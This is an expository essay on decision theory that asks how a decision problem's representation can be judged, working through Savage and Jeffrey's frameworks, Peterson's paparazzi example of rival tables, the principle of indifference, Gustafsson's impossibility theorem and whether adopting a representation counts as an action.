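# Whether an agent's representation of a decision can be evaluated by its consequences

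## What a representation of a decision contains

Decision theory studies how agents choose, and how they ought to choose, when they are unsure what their acts will lead to. Its standard rule is that an agent should pick the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. To apply the rule, the agent must first settle which acts are available, which facts about the world matter and what counts as an outcome. There is usually more than one way to do this.

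Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954) gives the example of a cook making an omelette. Five good eggs are already in a bowl, and a sixth, which may be rotten, lies beside it. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. In one description of this decision, only the state of the egg is uncertain, and a rotten egg in the bowl means no omelette. If the cook also doesn't know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelette, Savage uses four possibilities instead of two: the egg is good or rotten, and one rotten egg does or does not spoil the omelette. The eggs are the same in both descriptions, but the cook considers different possibilities and may choose differently.

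If the choice of a description can change what an agent does, then that choice has consequences and seems to be an act itself. Can an agent evaluate it as one, by the expected utility of adopting the description? How does that test relate to the more familiar requirements that a description be accurate, be objective, and fit what the agent cares about?

### The situation and its representation

A decision situation is the circumstances in which an agent has to choose, as they are before anyone describes them. A representation describes that situation in terms of acts, states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, introduces these terms with the example of getting to an appointment. If you walk, you will arrive a little late. If you take the bus, you will arrive early in light traffic, but in heavy traffic you will arrive very late and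 may lose the appointment.

The acts are the things the agent can do or refrain from doing, here taking the bus and walking. The states are the conditions outside the agent's control that help to determine what happens, here heavy and light traffic; they must exclude one another and together cover every possibility. An outcome is what results from one act in one state, such as arriving early and having paid for a ticket. A probability measures how likely the agent takes a state to be, and a utility measures how desirable the agent finds an outcome. Bradley's figures are these:

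| | Heavy traffic (probability 0.5) | Light traffic (probability 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bus | −2 | 1 |
| Walk | −1 | −1 |

The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(act) = P(S₁) × U(C₁) + … + P(Sₙ) × U(Cₙ)

where S₁ to Sₙ are the states and C₁ to Cₙ are the outcomes of the act in those states. The bus scores (0.5 × −2) + (0.5 × 1) = −0.5. Walking scores −1 whatever the traffic does, so the agent should take the bus. The answer depends on the probabilities, of course. If heavy traffic has probability p, the bus scores 1 − 3p, and walking becomes the better act once p rises above two thirds.

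That threshold also shows what the utility numbers mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the usual way of measuring utility, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The method is to find the gamble between a better and a worse outcome that the agent likes exactly as much as the outcome in the middle. If the two bus outcomes have utilities of −2 and 1, giving walking a utility of −1 means that the agent would be indifferent between walking and a gamble with a one-third chance of arriving early and a two-thirds chance of arriving very late. The zero point and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, so adding ten to every number in the table, or doubling them all, would not change the ranking of the acts.

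Real choices rarely come with such a table. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2009), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, observe that people face options like buying 100 shares of IBM or leaving the money in the bank, and that they construct the states while deliberating, by asking how one option differs from another and when it would turn out better. Their theory assumes only simple choices and yes/no questions about the world, from which the agent can build conditional plans such as "if the broker recommends IBM, buy IBM; otherwise buy Google." They prove that if the agent's preferences among such plans satisfy certain axioms, there exist states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities such that the agent prefers one plan to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. On this view, the states and outcomes are as subjective as the probabilities and utilities. *Language-based Decisions* (2021)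 builds on the same idea, with states that correspond to formulas in a language and outcomes drawn from the same set as the states. Some description of the decision is still needed, because someone has to supply the questions. Blume and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a language for the agent in place of Savage's set of states.

### Ranking acts requires a representation

Expected utility theory can rank options only once the agent has a representation of the decision. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, calls giving a problem formal structure a prerequisite for applying any formal decision theory. According to Bradley, expected utility theory neither requires agents to draw up a table of states and outcomes nor predicts that they will. It claims only that if an agent represents the problem in this way, only acts that maximise expected utility are rational. Where an agent cannot identify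 the options or the relevant states, or cannot judge their probabilities, the theory is "not false but inapplicable", according to the published version of the chapter, *Decision Problems*.

A situation also doesn't dictate what kind of table to draw. In *Decision Theory*, Bradley (2014) considers someone with a weight problem whose host offers another slice of chocolate cake. The difficulty is that the pleasure comes now and the risk to health comes later, not really that the outcome is uncertain, so Bradley replaces the columns for states with columns for times, "now" and "future". For the decision whether to build a motorway, the useful columns might be the people the road would benefit or harm. Within any kind of table, the agent can also make the rows and columns finer or coarser.

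Describing a decision in finer detail can break a tie between two acts. The lecture notes *Decision Theory, Lecture 1* give a version of the omelette problem with two acts, using the same bowl or a new one. The sixth egg is good with probability 0.8. Using the same bowl is worth 5 if the egg is good and −1 if it is rotten. Using a new bowl, which means another dish to wash, is worth 4 if the egg is good and 3 if it is rotten. Both acts therefore have an expected value of 3.8. Now suppose, for illustration, that the cook shares Savage's further doubt, thinks a rotten egg is as likely as not to leave the omelette edible, and values that omelette at 2. The expected value of using the same bowl is then (0.8 × 5) + (0.1 × 2) + (0.1 × −1) = 4.1, while that of using a new bowl is still 3.8.

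It is easy to say which description is better in this case, because the cook was in doubt and the coarser table left that out. The choice is harder between rival representations, which seem equally reasonable but recommend different acts. A paparazzi photographer deciding where to look for a celebrity can face such a pair. Bradley holds that some representations of a problem are better than others, that many are permissible, and that the solution should not depend on which permissible one the agent uses. Rival representations are a difficulty for anyone who accepts all three claims.

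### Savage's framework and Jeffrey's

Two frameworks dominate the field, and they differ in what they allow a representation to look like.

Savage treats states and outcomes as separate kinds of thing. A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant, and an outcome (Savage's word is "consequence") is anything that may happen to the person. An act is a function, meaning a rule that assigns one outcome to every state. For example, taking the bus is the rule that assigns "arrive late, pay for a ticket" to heavy traffic and "arrive early, pay for a ticket" to light traffic. An agent who changes the list of states or outcomes therefore changes the set of acts as well.

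Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among acts obey certain axioms, the agent ranks acts by expected utility. The preferences determine a unique probability for each state, and a utility for each outcome that is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit. The proof requires the agent to have preferences over every function from states to outcomes, including many that no one could carry out. The bus example has two states and three distinct outcomes, so there are nine functions, but the agent can carry out only two of them, taking the bus and walking. One of the other seven has the agent arriving early in heavy traffic and late in light traffic.

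The framework also restricts how an agent may describe a problem. An act and a state must together determine the outcome, the choice of act must not affect the probabilities of the states, and an outcome must be equally desirable in every state. A natural description can easily break these rules, as Bradley's example of health insurance shows. Suppose the states are good and poor health, and the outcomes are amounts of income after premiums and payouts. A sick person may need money more than a healthy one, or may enjoy it less, so the value of the income varies with the state. People with insurance may also take less care of themselves, in which case buying the policy changes the probability of good health. The agent can try to repair the description by giving more detail about the outcomes and by replacing "good health" with the genetic and environmental factors behind it. But the repairs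 interfere with one another, because more detailed outcomes help keep their value constant across states while making it harder to say exactly which outcome each act would produce.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a framework with fewer restrictions, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the central theorem. Acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, that is, things that can be true or false. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true at will. Whether a proposition counts as a state or an outcome depends on who is choosing: "it will rain" is a state for a farmer and, in Bradley's example, an outcome for a shaman with a rain dance. The desirability of a proposition p is an average over the different ways p₁, p₂ and so on in which it might come true:

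Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ given p)

The probabilities are conditional on the act, so the act may influence the states. Thoma's main example, a choice between a year on a boat and a year at home, brings out the difference. Life on the boat is worth 200 if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it is not, and staying home is worth 100. Living aboard is therefore the better choice if the probability of a seaworthy boat exceeds four ninths. Suppose that the probability is 0.4 overall but 0.6 given that the agent moves aboard, perhaps because people look after the boats they live on. With the overall figure the boat scores 92 and the agent stays home. With the conditional figure it scores 128 and the agent sets sail. Savage would not accept the first calculation either; he would ask for different states, ones that the agent's choice does not affect. Jeffrey's formula can take the problem as the agent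 sees it. (Decision theorists still disagree about whether the probability of a state given an act should track what the act causes or only what it is evidence for.)

Jeffrey's framework also has a property that Thoma calls partition invariance, which means that dividing a possibility more finely does not change the value of an act. If heavy traffic is split into two equally likely cases, one worth −3 because the appointment is lost and one worth −1 because the agent is merely late, the bus still scores (0.25 × −3) + (0.25 × −1) + (0.5 × 1) = −0.5. This makes the choice of a description harmless only if, as Thoma states, the agent has assigned the right utility to the coarse possibility. Someone who forgot that the appointment might be lost, and so valued heavy traffic at −1, would score the bus at 0. The formula would not reveal this mistake, and it does not supply acts that the agent has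 not thought of.

### Four ways to judge a representation

Since neither framework picks out a single representation for each situation, an agent needs some other ground for preferring one to another.

A representation is accurate if it gets the situation right and includes what the choice depends on, though every usable table is what Savage calls a small world, a simplified stand-in for a complete description. It fits the agent's values if its outcomes mark the differences the agent cares about. In Thoma's boat example, a table that includes storm damage but omits money is inadequate for someone who minds being poor. A representation is objective if something other than the agent's own outlook settles which representation is correct, so that two people in the same situation with the same evidence ought to describe it alike. Bradley does not take up that demand, and aims to advise agents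 given their own understanding of the problem rather than tell them what the problem really is.

The remaining standard is a representation's consequences, meaning how well an agent can expect to do by using it to choose. Bradley holds a similar view, that one way of framing a problem is better than another if it is more helpful for reaching a decision, where helpfulness depends on both the quality of the decisions and the time and effort they take. An agent who tried to list every feature of the world would run out of time before choosing anything, so a less complete table can be better than a more complete one by this standard. The value of a representation is then the expected utility of the acts it leads the agent to choose, minus the disutility of the time and effort spent using it. But to calculate this value, the agent needs probabilities and utilities, which are themselves parts of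 a representation.

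## Two reasonable representations that recommend different acts

If every decision situation had one correct representation, an agent could use that representation's probabilities and utilities to judge all the others. In *The decision matrix*, a chapter of his textbook *An Introduction to Decision Theory* (2009), the philosopher Martin Peterson agrees that ranking acts requires a representation, but doubts that the situation always determines which one to use. His example is a photographer who can set up the same problem in two ways and get opposite answers.

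### The photographer's two tables

You are a paparazzi photographer, and rumour has it that the actress Julia Roberts will show up in Paris, Los Angeles or New York. You know nothing about the probability of each city. You can stay in America or catch a plane to Paris. The forum thread *Rival formalizations of a decision problem* quotes the example in full, with these payoffs (the payoff for flying already includes the price of the ticket):

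| | Paris | Los Angeles | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Fly to Paris | $5,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |

Peterson asks the reader not to worry about why a photographer in Paris would earn $6,000 when Roberts is in America.

Since you know nothing about the probabilities, you might give each city a probability of 1/3. The columns for Los Angeles and New York are identical, so you can merge them into a single column, "America", with a probability of 2/3. But you could also merge the two columns before thinking about probabilities at all. You would then have two states, Paris and America, and since you know nothing about their probabilities either, you would give each 1/2. Treating dollars as utilities, the results are:

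| | Probability of Paris | Expected value of staying | Expected value of flying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities, then merge | 1/3 | $6,667 | $5,667 |
| Merge, then equal probabilities | 1/2 | $5,000 | $5,500 |

You should stay if you use the first row and fly if you use the second. If p is the probability of Paris, staying is worth 10,000(1 − p) and flying is worth 5,000p + 6,000(1 − p), or 6,000 − 1,000p. The two are equal when p is 4/9, which lies between 1/3 and 1/2. (One commenter in the thread gets 4/11 instead, having written 6,000 + 1,000p for flying.)

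### Rules that turn one representation into another

Both tables come from the same two rules. Under the principle of insufficient reason, an agent who does not know the probabilities of the states may replace the problem with one in which all the states are equally probable. Under the merger of states rule, the agent should combine states that yield identical outcomes under every act into one state, adding their probabilities if they are known.

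Neither rule picks an act. Peterson calls such rules transformative decision rules and wrote a doctoral thesis on them, *Transformative Decision Rules* (2003). They alter the representation of a decision by changing its acts, states, probabilities or values. One example is the de minimis principle, which lets an agent ignore possibilities that are improbable enough. Another is Isaac Levi's condition of E-admissibility, for agents who accept more than one assignment of probabilities. It removes every act that maximises expected utility under none of those assignments.

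The thesis also shows how to break down the principle of maximising expected utility itself into a sequence of transformative rules. If that is right, there is no sharp line between setting up a decision and solving it, and anyone arguing about whether the photographer may merge two columns is already arguing about how to decide.

A set of transformative rules is order-independent if the order in which an agent applies them does not matter. Peterson argues that any reasonable set must be order-independent, by proving that this follows from structural conditions that any such set should satisfy. On this view, there is no uniform sequence, such as simplifying first and assigning probabilities afterwards, that an agent ought to follow in framing a decision. The view has some appeal, because if each rule, whenever it applies, gives the agent a representation at least as reasonable as the one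 before, then an agent who applies two rules makes no bad step in either order.

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld found a problem in one of Peterson's axiomatisations. *Order-Independent Transformative Decision Rules* (Peterson and Hansson 2005) replaces that axiomatisation with one that needs a single axiom, and shows that this resolves the problem.

The repair leaves open what to conclude about the photographer, whose two rules give different tables depending on which is applied first. If order-independence requires the same table either way, then insufficient reason and merger of states do not form a reasonable set, and the photographer should give up or restrict one of them. If it requires only that the tables be equally reasonable, the photographer can keep both rules and accept that the tables favour different acts. Peterson's discussion points towards accepting both tables, on the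 ground that it seems question-begging to insist that one must be better.

A commenter in the thread who signs as Derek thinks that Peterson has misapplied the rules. On his reading, the merger rule allows an agent to add probabilities only if they are known, and the photographer invoked insufficient reason because they were not. Derek concludes that the photographer should merge first, which gives Paris a probability of 1/2. This isn't convincing, because once the photographer has given Los Angeles and New York 1/3 each, the probability calculus requires a probability of 2/3 for one or the other, wherever the numbers came from. At most, Derek's reading might be a reason not to assign the thirds at all.

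The doctoral thesis concludes more broadly that, in general, no single representation of a decision problem is strictly better than all the alternatives. This alone is fairly mild, since two tables that differ only in the order of their columns are equally good and it doesn't matter which is used. The photographer's case is more serious because the choice of table affects what the photographer does.

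### Is this only the old trouble with indifference?

Several commenters in the thread reply that the example has little to do with decision theory. The principle of insufficient reason, now usually called the principle of indifference, goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace in the eighteenth century. Critics have long complained that the probabilities it gives depend on how the possibilities are divided up. Ramsey (1922), discussing John Maynard Keynes's work on probability, credits Keynes with showing that the principle in its usual form leads to contradictions.

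On this diagnosis, the photographer has given two probabilities to one proposition, that Roberts will be in Paris. One commenter says that you can know nothing about each of the three states or nothing about either of the two, but not both. Another says that the photographer has only part of a decision problem until the probabilities are assigned. The answers differ because making three states equally probable adds different information to the problem than making two states equally probable.

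The diagnosis seems correct but incomplete. Once the photographer settles on a probability for Paris, merging the American cities changes nothing, as the partition invariance of Jeffrey's framework would lead one to expect. But the photographer still needs a probability, and the critics disagree about what it should be. Some prefer to list the three cities separately, because merging two of them discards the information that America contains two of the three places in the rumour. Derek prefers 1/2. A third commenter asks what would happen if Paris were subdivided into two districts. If each district counted as a state alongside Los Angeles and New York, there would be four equally probable states, the probability of Paris would again be 1/2, and the photographer should fly. Always choosing the more detailed list therefore doesn't settle the disagreement, since one can subdivide any of the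 cities.

Some philosophers think a more careful version of the principle is defensible. *How to be indifferent* defends it as a requirement on possibilities that are evidentially symmetric, meaning that the agent's evidence supports none of them more than any other. The photographer would then have to ask whether the evidence supports Paris and America equally, and the number of American cities in the rumour might be a reason to think it doesn't. Eva, in *Principles of Indifference*, replaces numerical probabilities with judgements about which of two possibilities deserves more confidence. Eva considers two versions of the principle in these terms, finds that one leads to patently irrational states of mind, and defends the other.

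Giving up the principle altogether may also be harder than it looks. In *A Rehabilitation of the Principle of Insufficient Reason*, Sinn (1980) argues that two of the axioms behind expected utility already imply it, so that someone who knows the possible states but has no information about their plausibility must act as if each had the same objective probability. This gives an expected utility maximiser a reason to take the photographer's equal probabilities seriously, but it assumes that the agent knows what the possible states are, and the photographer is unsure whether to count two or three.

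One could also deny that the photographer is ignorant. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz does not think there are real situations in which an agent cannot assign probabilities to the states, and he considers all the rules for deciding without them terrible. Most photographers would certainly know something about where Roberts lives and works, and which cities attract celebrities. One commenter suggests asking whether the probability of Paris is below the threshold, which is a good approach once the threshold is corrected to 4/9. It replaces an argument about columns with a question that evidence can help answer, and a photographer who can answer it no longer has rival representations. However, two photographers with the same evidence might still answer it differently.

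### Rivals without equal probabilities

In the photographer's case, the problem disappears if the agent avoids the principle of indifference, at least with some well-known rules for deciding without probabilities. The maximin rule selects the act whose worst outcome is best. Staying could earn nothing and flying earns at least $5,000, so the photographer should fly. The minimax regret rule selects the act with the smallest maximum shortfall, where a shortfall is how much less an act earns than the best act for the same state. Staying leaves the photographer $5,000 short if Roberts is in Paris, and flying leaves the photographer $4,000 short if Roberts is in America, so the photographer should again fly. Merging Los Angeles and New York affects neither calculation.

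Such rules have costs of their own. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, argues that every plausible rule for decisions under ignorance is sensitive to how the agent divides up the states. The argument is an impossibility theorem. Gustafsson lists five conditions and shows that no rule can satisfy all of them:

- Splitting a state into two duplicates should not change how the agent ranks two acts.
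- If two acts are the only ones available and differ only in that their outcomes in two states have traded places, and neither state is more probable than the other, the agent should be indifferent between them.
- Adding another act should not change how the agent ranks the original two.
- If one act is at least as preferred as another, and that act is at least as preferred as a third, then the first should be at least as preferred as the third.
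- If one act is at least as good as another in every state and better in some state, the agent should prefer it.

The proof needs only small numbers. Start with two states, S₁ and S₂. Act A has a utility of 2 in S₁ and 1 in S₂, while act B has 1 in S₁ and 2 in S₂. The agent has no reason to think either state more probable, so the symmetry condition makes the agent indifferent between A and B. Now split S₂ into two duplicates and add an act C:

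| | S₁ | S₂, first part | S₂, second part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Act B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Act C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Splitting S₂ and adding C should not change the agent's indifference between A and B. B and C differ only in that their outcomes in S₁ and the second part of S₂ are swapped. By symmetry, the agent is indifferent between B and C when they are the only two acts, and adding A should not change that. So the agent is also indifferent between A and C. But C is never worse than A and is better in the first part of S₂, so the agent ought to prefer C.

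Every rule has to break at least one of the conditions. Maximin breaks the dominance condition. Suppose the photographer could also accept a desk job that pays $5,000 whether or not Roberts is in Paris. Maximin would rank the job equal to flying to Paris, although flying pays the same if she is there and $1,000 more if she is not. Minimax regret breaks the dominance condition too, and can change its ranking of two acts when a third becomes available. Leximin fixes maximin's dominance problem by comparing the second-worst outcomes when the worst ones tie, and so on, but this makes the number of duplicate states matter again.

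None of these steps assigns equal probabilities, so rival representations can arise without the principle of indifference. But the symmetry condition is closely related to that principle. The proof applies the condition to S₁ and S₂, and then to S₁ and a part of S₂. Someone could object that an agent can't be equally ignorant about both pairs, much as the commenters objected about cities and continents. In reply to a related worry, Gustafsson points out that maximin, minimax regret and other competitors of Laplace's rule also satisfy the symmetry condition, so it doesn't commit anyone to equal probabilities in general. That is true, but it doesn't settle the level at which the symmetry holds. An agent who rejects one of the two applications has to explain why S₁ should be compared with S₂ and not with its parts.

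A principle for counting states would help here. Gustafsson considers treating two states as distinct if and only if some possible act has different outcomes in them. If only the available acts counted, Los Angeles and New York would be one state for the photographer, Paris would have a probability of 1/2, and flying would be better than staying. Adding a poor third act, such as booking a Los Angeles studio that earns $1,000 if Roberts is in that city and nothing otherwise, would make the two American cities distinct, lower the probability of Paris to 1/3, and make staying better than flying, even though the photographer would never choose that act. Counting all possible acts avoids this problem, but Gustafsson acknowledges that it would probably produce a huge number of states, because for almost any way of splitting a state, some possible act has different outcomes in the two parts.

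Rival representations can arise even when the agent knows all the probabilities, if the agent also accepts the de minimis principle. In an example from Peterson's chapter, insuring a $100,000 house against fire costs $100. Suppose faulty wiring and lightning each have a 0.0008 probability of burning the house down, and the owner ignores any state with a probability below 0.001. If the owner merges the two kinds of fire first, their combined probability is 0.0016, the expected loss without insurance is $160, and the owner should buy the policy. If the owner discards improbable states first, both kinds of fire are ignored and the policy looks like a waste of $100.

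This pair of tables is less puzzling than the photographer's, because the owner can return to the original table and find that buying insurance has the higher expected value. But everyone must leave remote possibilities out of their decisions, which means relying on some rule like the de minimis principle, and people rarely have the complete table to check the result. Some difficulty therefore remains, though it is natural to blame the principle here, or at least to insist that the owner apply it only after merging.

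Causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they can be expected to cause, raises a similar issue. The forum post *Decision theory and partition dependence* notes that James Joyce's version of the theory gives the same values however the agent divides the possibilities, while David Lewis's and Jordan Howard Sobel's versions must specify which divisions are adequate. A calculation that uses an inadequate division can go wrong, like the boat calculation that ignores how moving aboard affects the boat's seaworthiness. But the theory itself is supposed to rule out one of the tables, so this is not a case of rival representations.

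### One correct table or one stable verdict

One might want uniqueness from an objective representation, meaning that every situation has a single correct representation. One might also want stability, meaning that all the permissible representations of a situation lead to the same choice. Uniqueness guarantees stability, since there is only one permissible table to choose by, but stability is possible without it. In the bus example, the agent can treat heavy traffic as one state or as two, and the expected utility of taking the bus is −0.5 either way.

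Peterson's general thesis, that no representation need be strictly better than all the others, contradicts only uniqueness. Someone could accept it and still hope that the best representations always agree about what to do. If the photographer's two tables really are equally reasonable, that hope is mistaken too, because the tables recommend different acts.

Bradley wants a decision theory to give stable verdicts without requiring a unique representation of the problem. Bradley also wants the theory to be "representation tolerant", meaning that agents can apply it to whatever representation they find useful. This favours Jeffrey's theory over Savage's more restrictive one. But a tolerant theory need not give stable verdicts. The photographer can apply Jeffrey's formula to either table without breaking any of the theory's rules, yet staying has the higher value in one table and flying has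 the higher value in the other.

Bradley does have an answer for a photographer who has opinions about the probabilities. The theory aims to make an agent's preferences consistent with the agent's own beliefs. A table that puts Paris at 1/2 misrepresents someone who believes the probability is 1/3, so it isn't permissible for that person. This answer provides stability for each agent but not uniqueness, because a second photographer with the same evidence may rationally believe something else.

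A photographer with no opinion is harder to help. Bradley advises agents to describe a problem in terms of features they can judge. There is little point in listing states of the weather if you have no idea whether it will rain. The photographer might do better to think about film schedules or award ceremonies than about cities. But this doesn't help a photographer who has no information about those either.

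Such a photographer could decline to pick a probability. Some philosophers hold the wide interval view, on which a completely ignorant agent should be represented by the set of all probability functions instead of a single one. *An Argument for the Principle of Indifference and Against the Wide Interval View* rejects this view in favour of indifference. On the wide interval view, the photographer's set includes every probability of Paris from 0 to 1. Staying is best for those below 4/9, and flying is best for those above it. Both acts therefore pass Levi's test of E-admissibility, whether the table has two columns or three. Since both pass, the test doesn't settle whether the photographer should buy a ticket.

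## Whether adopting a representation is an action

The photographer with two tables and no evidence might choose between them by asking which one would have better consequences if used. This treats using a table as something the photographer can choose to do, like staying or flying. But decision theory doesn't evaluate everything that happens to a person. A sneeze can have consequences, but it would be odd to ask whether sneezing maximised the sneezer's expected utility. Adopting a representation (coming to use it to choose an act) might be more like flying to Paris or more like sneezing.

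### What makes something an option

Options are the things whose expected utilities an agent compares. Thoma calls the rows of a decision table actions open to the agent, and Jeffrey speaks of what the agent can make true at will. These phrases leave unclear what makes an action open to an agent, or what it takes for an agent to be able to make something true at will.

According to Schwarz's *Objects of Choice* (2020), you can do something if an available decision would bring it about, and a decision is available if you would make it given suitably different beliefs and desires. Whether a hiker at a junction turns left or right depends on what the hiker believes and wants, whereas someone who falls out of a helicopter will hit the ground whatever they believe or want. The account requires a decision, and not just a change in your state of mind, because such a change could make you believe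 that Sydney is the capital of Australia, which you can't believe just by willing it. It doesn't require freedom from causes, since decision theory applies even to robots whose actions are predictable from their design and inputs.

An option's description must also suit what the agent knows. Suppose you find a shrub whose berries might be blueberries or poisonous tutsan berries. They are in fact blueberries, so eating one would be eating a blueberry. But if you enter the option in your decision table as "eat a blueberry", you leave out the risk of poisoning, and the act looks better than it should. Describing the option as "eat a berry from this shrub" keeps that risk in the calculation.

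Mullen (2018), in *Options for Decision Theory*, concludes from this sort of case that an agent's options are typically decisions that the agent is certain of being able to make, because an option has to be available both in fact and from the agent's own perspective. Schwarz doubts that anyone has such certainty, since you could be unsure even of what you have decided. Schwarz's theory replaces ordinary descriptions of acts with bare labels for the internal states that control behaviour. The disagreement matters little in practice, because Schwarz accepts that an ordinary description such as "eat a berry from this shrub" is usually adequate.

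Finally, an option needs alternatives, and Schwarz proposes two conditions on the list of options. Anything the agent can bring about must result from some option on the list, so a hiker's list that includes only "turn left" is defective. And no option should follow logically from another, so "take one of the paths" isn't a third option besides "turn left" and "turn right".

### An analyst draws a decision tree

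Suppose a company is being sued for $1 million. It can settle for $300,000 or go to trial, where it has a 40% chance of losing the full amount. An analyst at the company is considering drawing a decision tree, a diagram whose branches stand for choices and chance events in the order they occur. The analyst could draw a small tree with only these two choices, spend another two days on a larger one that includes legal moves before the trial, or draw nothing and leave the decision to the lawyers' instincts.

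Drawing either tree passes all the tests. The analyst's decision would bring it about, and someone in more of a hurry would decide differently. The analyst knows how to draw both trees and has alternatives to each. The company can also use the finished tree to choose, because the directors can resolve to go by it without believing every figure in it. The philosopher Michael Bratman distinguishes believing something from accepting it for a particular piece of planning, as when someone plans building work on the assumption that costs will come in at the top of the estimate. Acceptance of this kind is voluntary in a way that belief is not.

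The analyst cannot, however, choose a tree under the description "whichever tree leads to the better result". Schwarz has a parallel case with two berries. You know that one is a blueberry and the other a tutsan berry, but not which is which. You may be certain that some decision of yours would result in your eating the blueberry. But you couldn't become certain, just by deciding, that you were about to eat it, so "eat the blueberry" isn't an option. Your options are to eat the berry on the left, to eat the one on the right or to eat neither. The analyst likewise has to choose between a small tree and a large one without knowing which is better.

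Which representations an analyst can choose also depends on what the analyst has thought of. Suppose someone believes that the options are A and B when they are really A and C. B and C are both better than A. It seems wrong to require C, which the person is unaware of, and wrong to require B, which is impossible. Schwarz raises this as a difficulty for any theory of options, and it applies to representations too. An analyst who has never heard of applying to have a claim dismissed can't deliberately choose a tree with that branch, even though it would be easy to draw. The analyst can still choose to ask a lawyer whether anything is missing.

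Peterson (2008) gives a formal account of framing in *Non-Bayesian Decision Theory*, whose third chapter is titled "Choosing what to decide". The title describes settling on a representation as a choice, though people also speak of choosing where no one compares expected utilities. Peterson treats a representation as four sets, containing acts, states, probability functions and utility functions. The last two sets can start empty and fill up as the agent works on the problem, so representing a problem takes time. Applying a transformative rule, such as one that merges two states, changes these sets but is not one of the acts in the first set. Treating it as an act and comparing it with alternatives requires a second representation, whose acts are the different ways of setting up the original problem.

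An analyst can't deliberately choose every representation they use. To choose between the two trees, they need some idea of which trees are possible and what resources each would require, and this is already a representation of that choice. They may have chosen this representation too, but only by using another, and this regress can't continue forever.

### A stranger who seems threatening

Suppose you are walking home at night and hear quick footsteps behind you. The person strikes you as a threat, and you cross the road. You could have taken the person for a commuter late for a train, but you didn't decide which way to see them.

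How the stranger strikes you depends on your state of mind. If you had known that the last train was about to leave, you might have thought of a commuter at once. Under the generous test, you can do anything that some change in your state of mind would bring about, so seeing the stranger as a threat passes. But it fails Schwarz's improved test because no decision comes between your attitudes and the way you see the stranger. Believing that Sydney is the capital of Australia is similar in this respect. The economist Michael Bacharach similarly held that players do not choose the frames through which they see a game.

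Choosing an option doesn't require conscious thought, so the lack of conscious thought doesn't by itself show that seeing a threat isn't an option. Schwarz discusses Jeffrey's example of an experienced marksman who adjusts posture and aim to the wind and the quality of the rifle. The marksman in effect chooses among thousands of joint positions without thinking about them in those terms. Yet the direction of the rifle is under the marksman's voluntary control and can be explained by the marksman's goals and information. Seeing a threat is different because you can't make the stranger look harmless by deciding to, whereas the marksman could decide to point the rifle elsewhere.

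You can still try to change your impression that the stranger is dangerous by looking round or reminding yourself how rarely anyone is attacked on this street. You can also try to see the stranger as a commuter, and trying is an action on Mullen's account even when it fails. Mullen's example is Benny, whose arm has been strapped down without his knowledge. When Benny intends to raise the arm, nerves fire and muscles contract, and these events are his trying to raise it, although the arm doesn't move. With a few seconds to think, you can even adopt a different representation while the stranger still seems dangerous, by deciding to go by the crime figures rather than your alarm. But you have no power over the first impression, and if you act on it at once, you use a representation that you didn't choose.

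Over a longer period, you can also influence your first impressions, for example by taking a self-defence course or seeing a therapist. Blaise Pascal similarly advised people who wanted to believe in God but couldn't to behave as believers do until belief followed. The new way of seeing is then an outcome of an act, so it belongs in the cells of a decision table, in the row for an act such as "take the course".

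A decision table can give bad advice if it lists as an option something that can happen without being chosen. In one of Schwarz's examples, you will be rewarded for closing your eyes unintentionally and punished for closing them intentionally. You can't make yourself close them unintentionally, so you sensibly keep them open. But if you did close your eyes, it would most likely be by accident, so "close my eyes" has a high expected utility. If the table lists it as an option, keeping them open looks irrational.

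Representations can have the same feature. Suppose that most job candidates who see an interview as a friendly chat do so spontaneously and do well, while those who force themselves to treat it as one seem insincere. "See the interview as a friendly chat" would then have a high expected utility, even for a nervous candidate who can only force it. But the option available to that candidate is "try to treat it as a chat", which may be worse than being nervous.

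### The event, the policy and the content

Evaluating a representation can mean evaluating a particular occasion of adopting it, a policy of using it, or the description itself, and it is easy not to specify which.

Each adoption of a representation is an event that happens at a particular time, such as the directors' decision on Monday to use the small tree, or the moment when the footsteps began to sound threatening to you. Like any event, it has causes and effects. The directors' decision is also an act, unlike your alarm at the footsteps.

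A policy can be worth having even if some of the occasions it covers would be better handled differently. The company might require a large tree for every claim against it. If the extra work costs $5,000 and reveals a saving of $70,000 in one claim out of ten, the policy gains $2,000 per claim on average. But for a claim of $1,500, the work would cost more than the claim itself. The company could make an exception for small claims, but each exception makes the rule harder to apply, and eventually the staff would spend more time deciding whether to draw a tree than they save by not drawing it.

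Mullen assumes that an option is something the agent can start doing immediately. Although the directors can't carry out ten years of tree-drawing on Monday, they can decide on the policy that day and instruct the staff to follow it. The value of doing so depends on whether the staff and the directors will follow the policy later.

The content of a representation is the description itself, here the tree with its branches and numbers. It can be accurate or inaccurate whether or not anyone uses it, but it has consequences only through what people do with it, such as drawing it, believing it, publishing it or choosing by it. Two companies can use the same tree with different results if one company's directors misread the figures. Peterson's thesis that no representation need be strictly better than all the others is most naturally a claim about contents. It doesn't imply that using one representation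 is as good as using another, since equally reasonable contents may differ in how much effort they take to use.

### How adoption has consequences

Many of the consequences of adopting a representation come through the act it leads to. With the small tree, going to trial has an expected cost of 0.4 × $1 million, or $400,000, so the company settles for $300,000. Suppose the larger tree adds an application to dismiss the claim, which costs $20,000, has a 30% chance of success and leaves the company free to settle if it fails. The expected cost of applying is $20,000 + (0.7 × $300,000), or $230,000. The company therefore applies and, by the figures in the larger tree, can expect to save $70,000.

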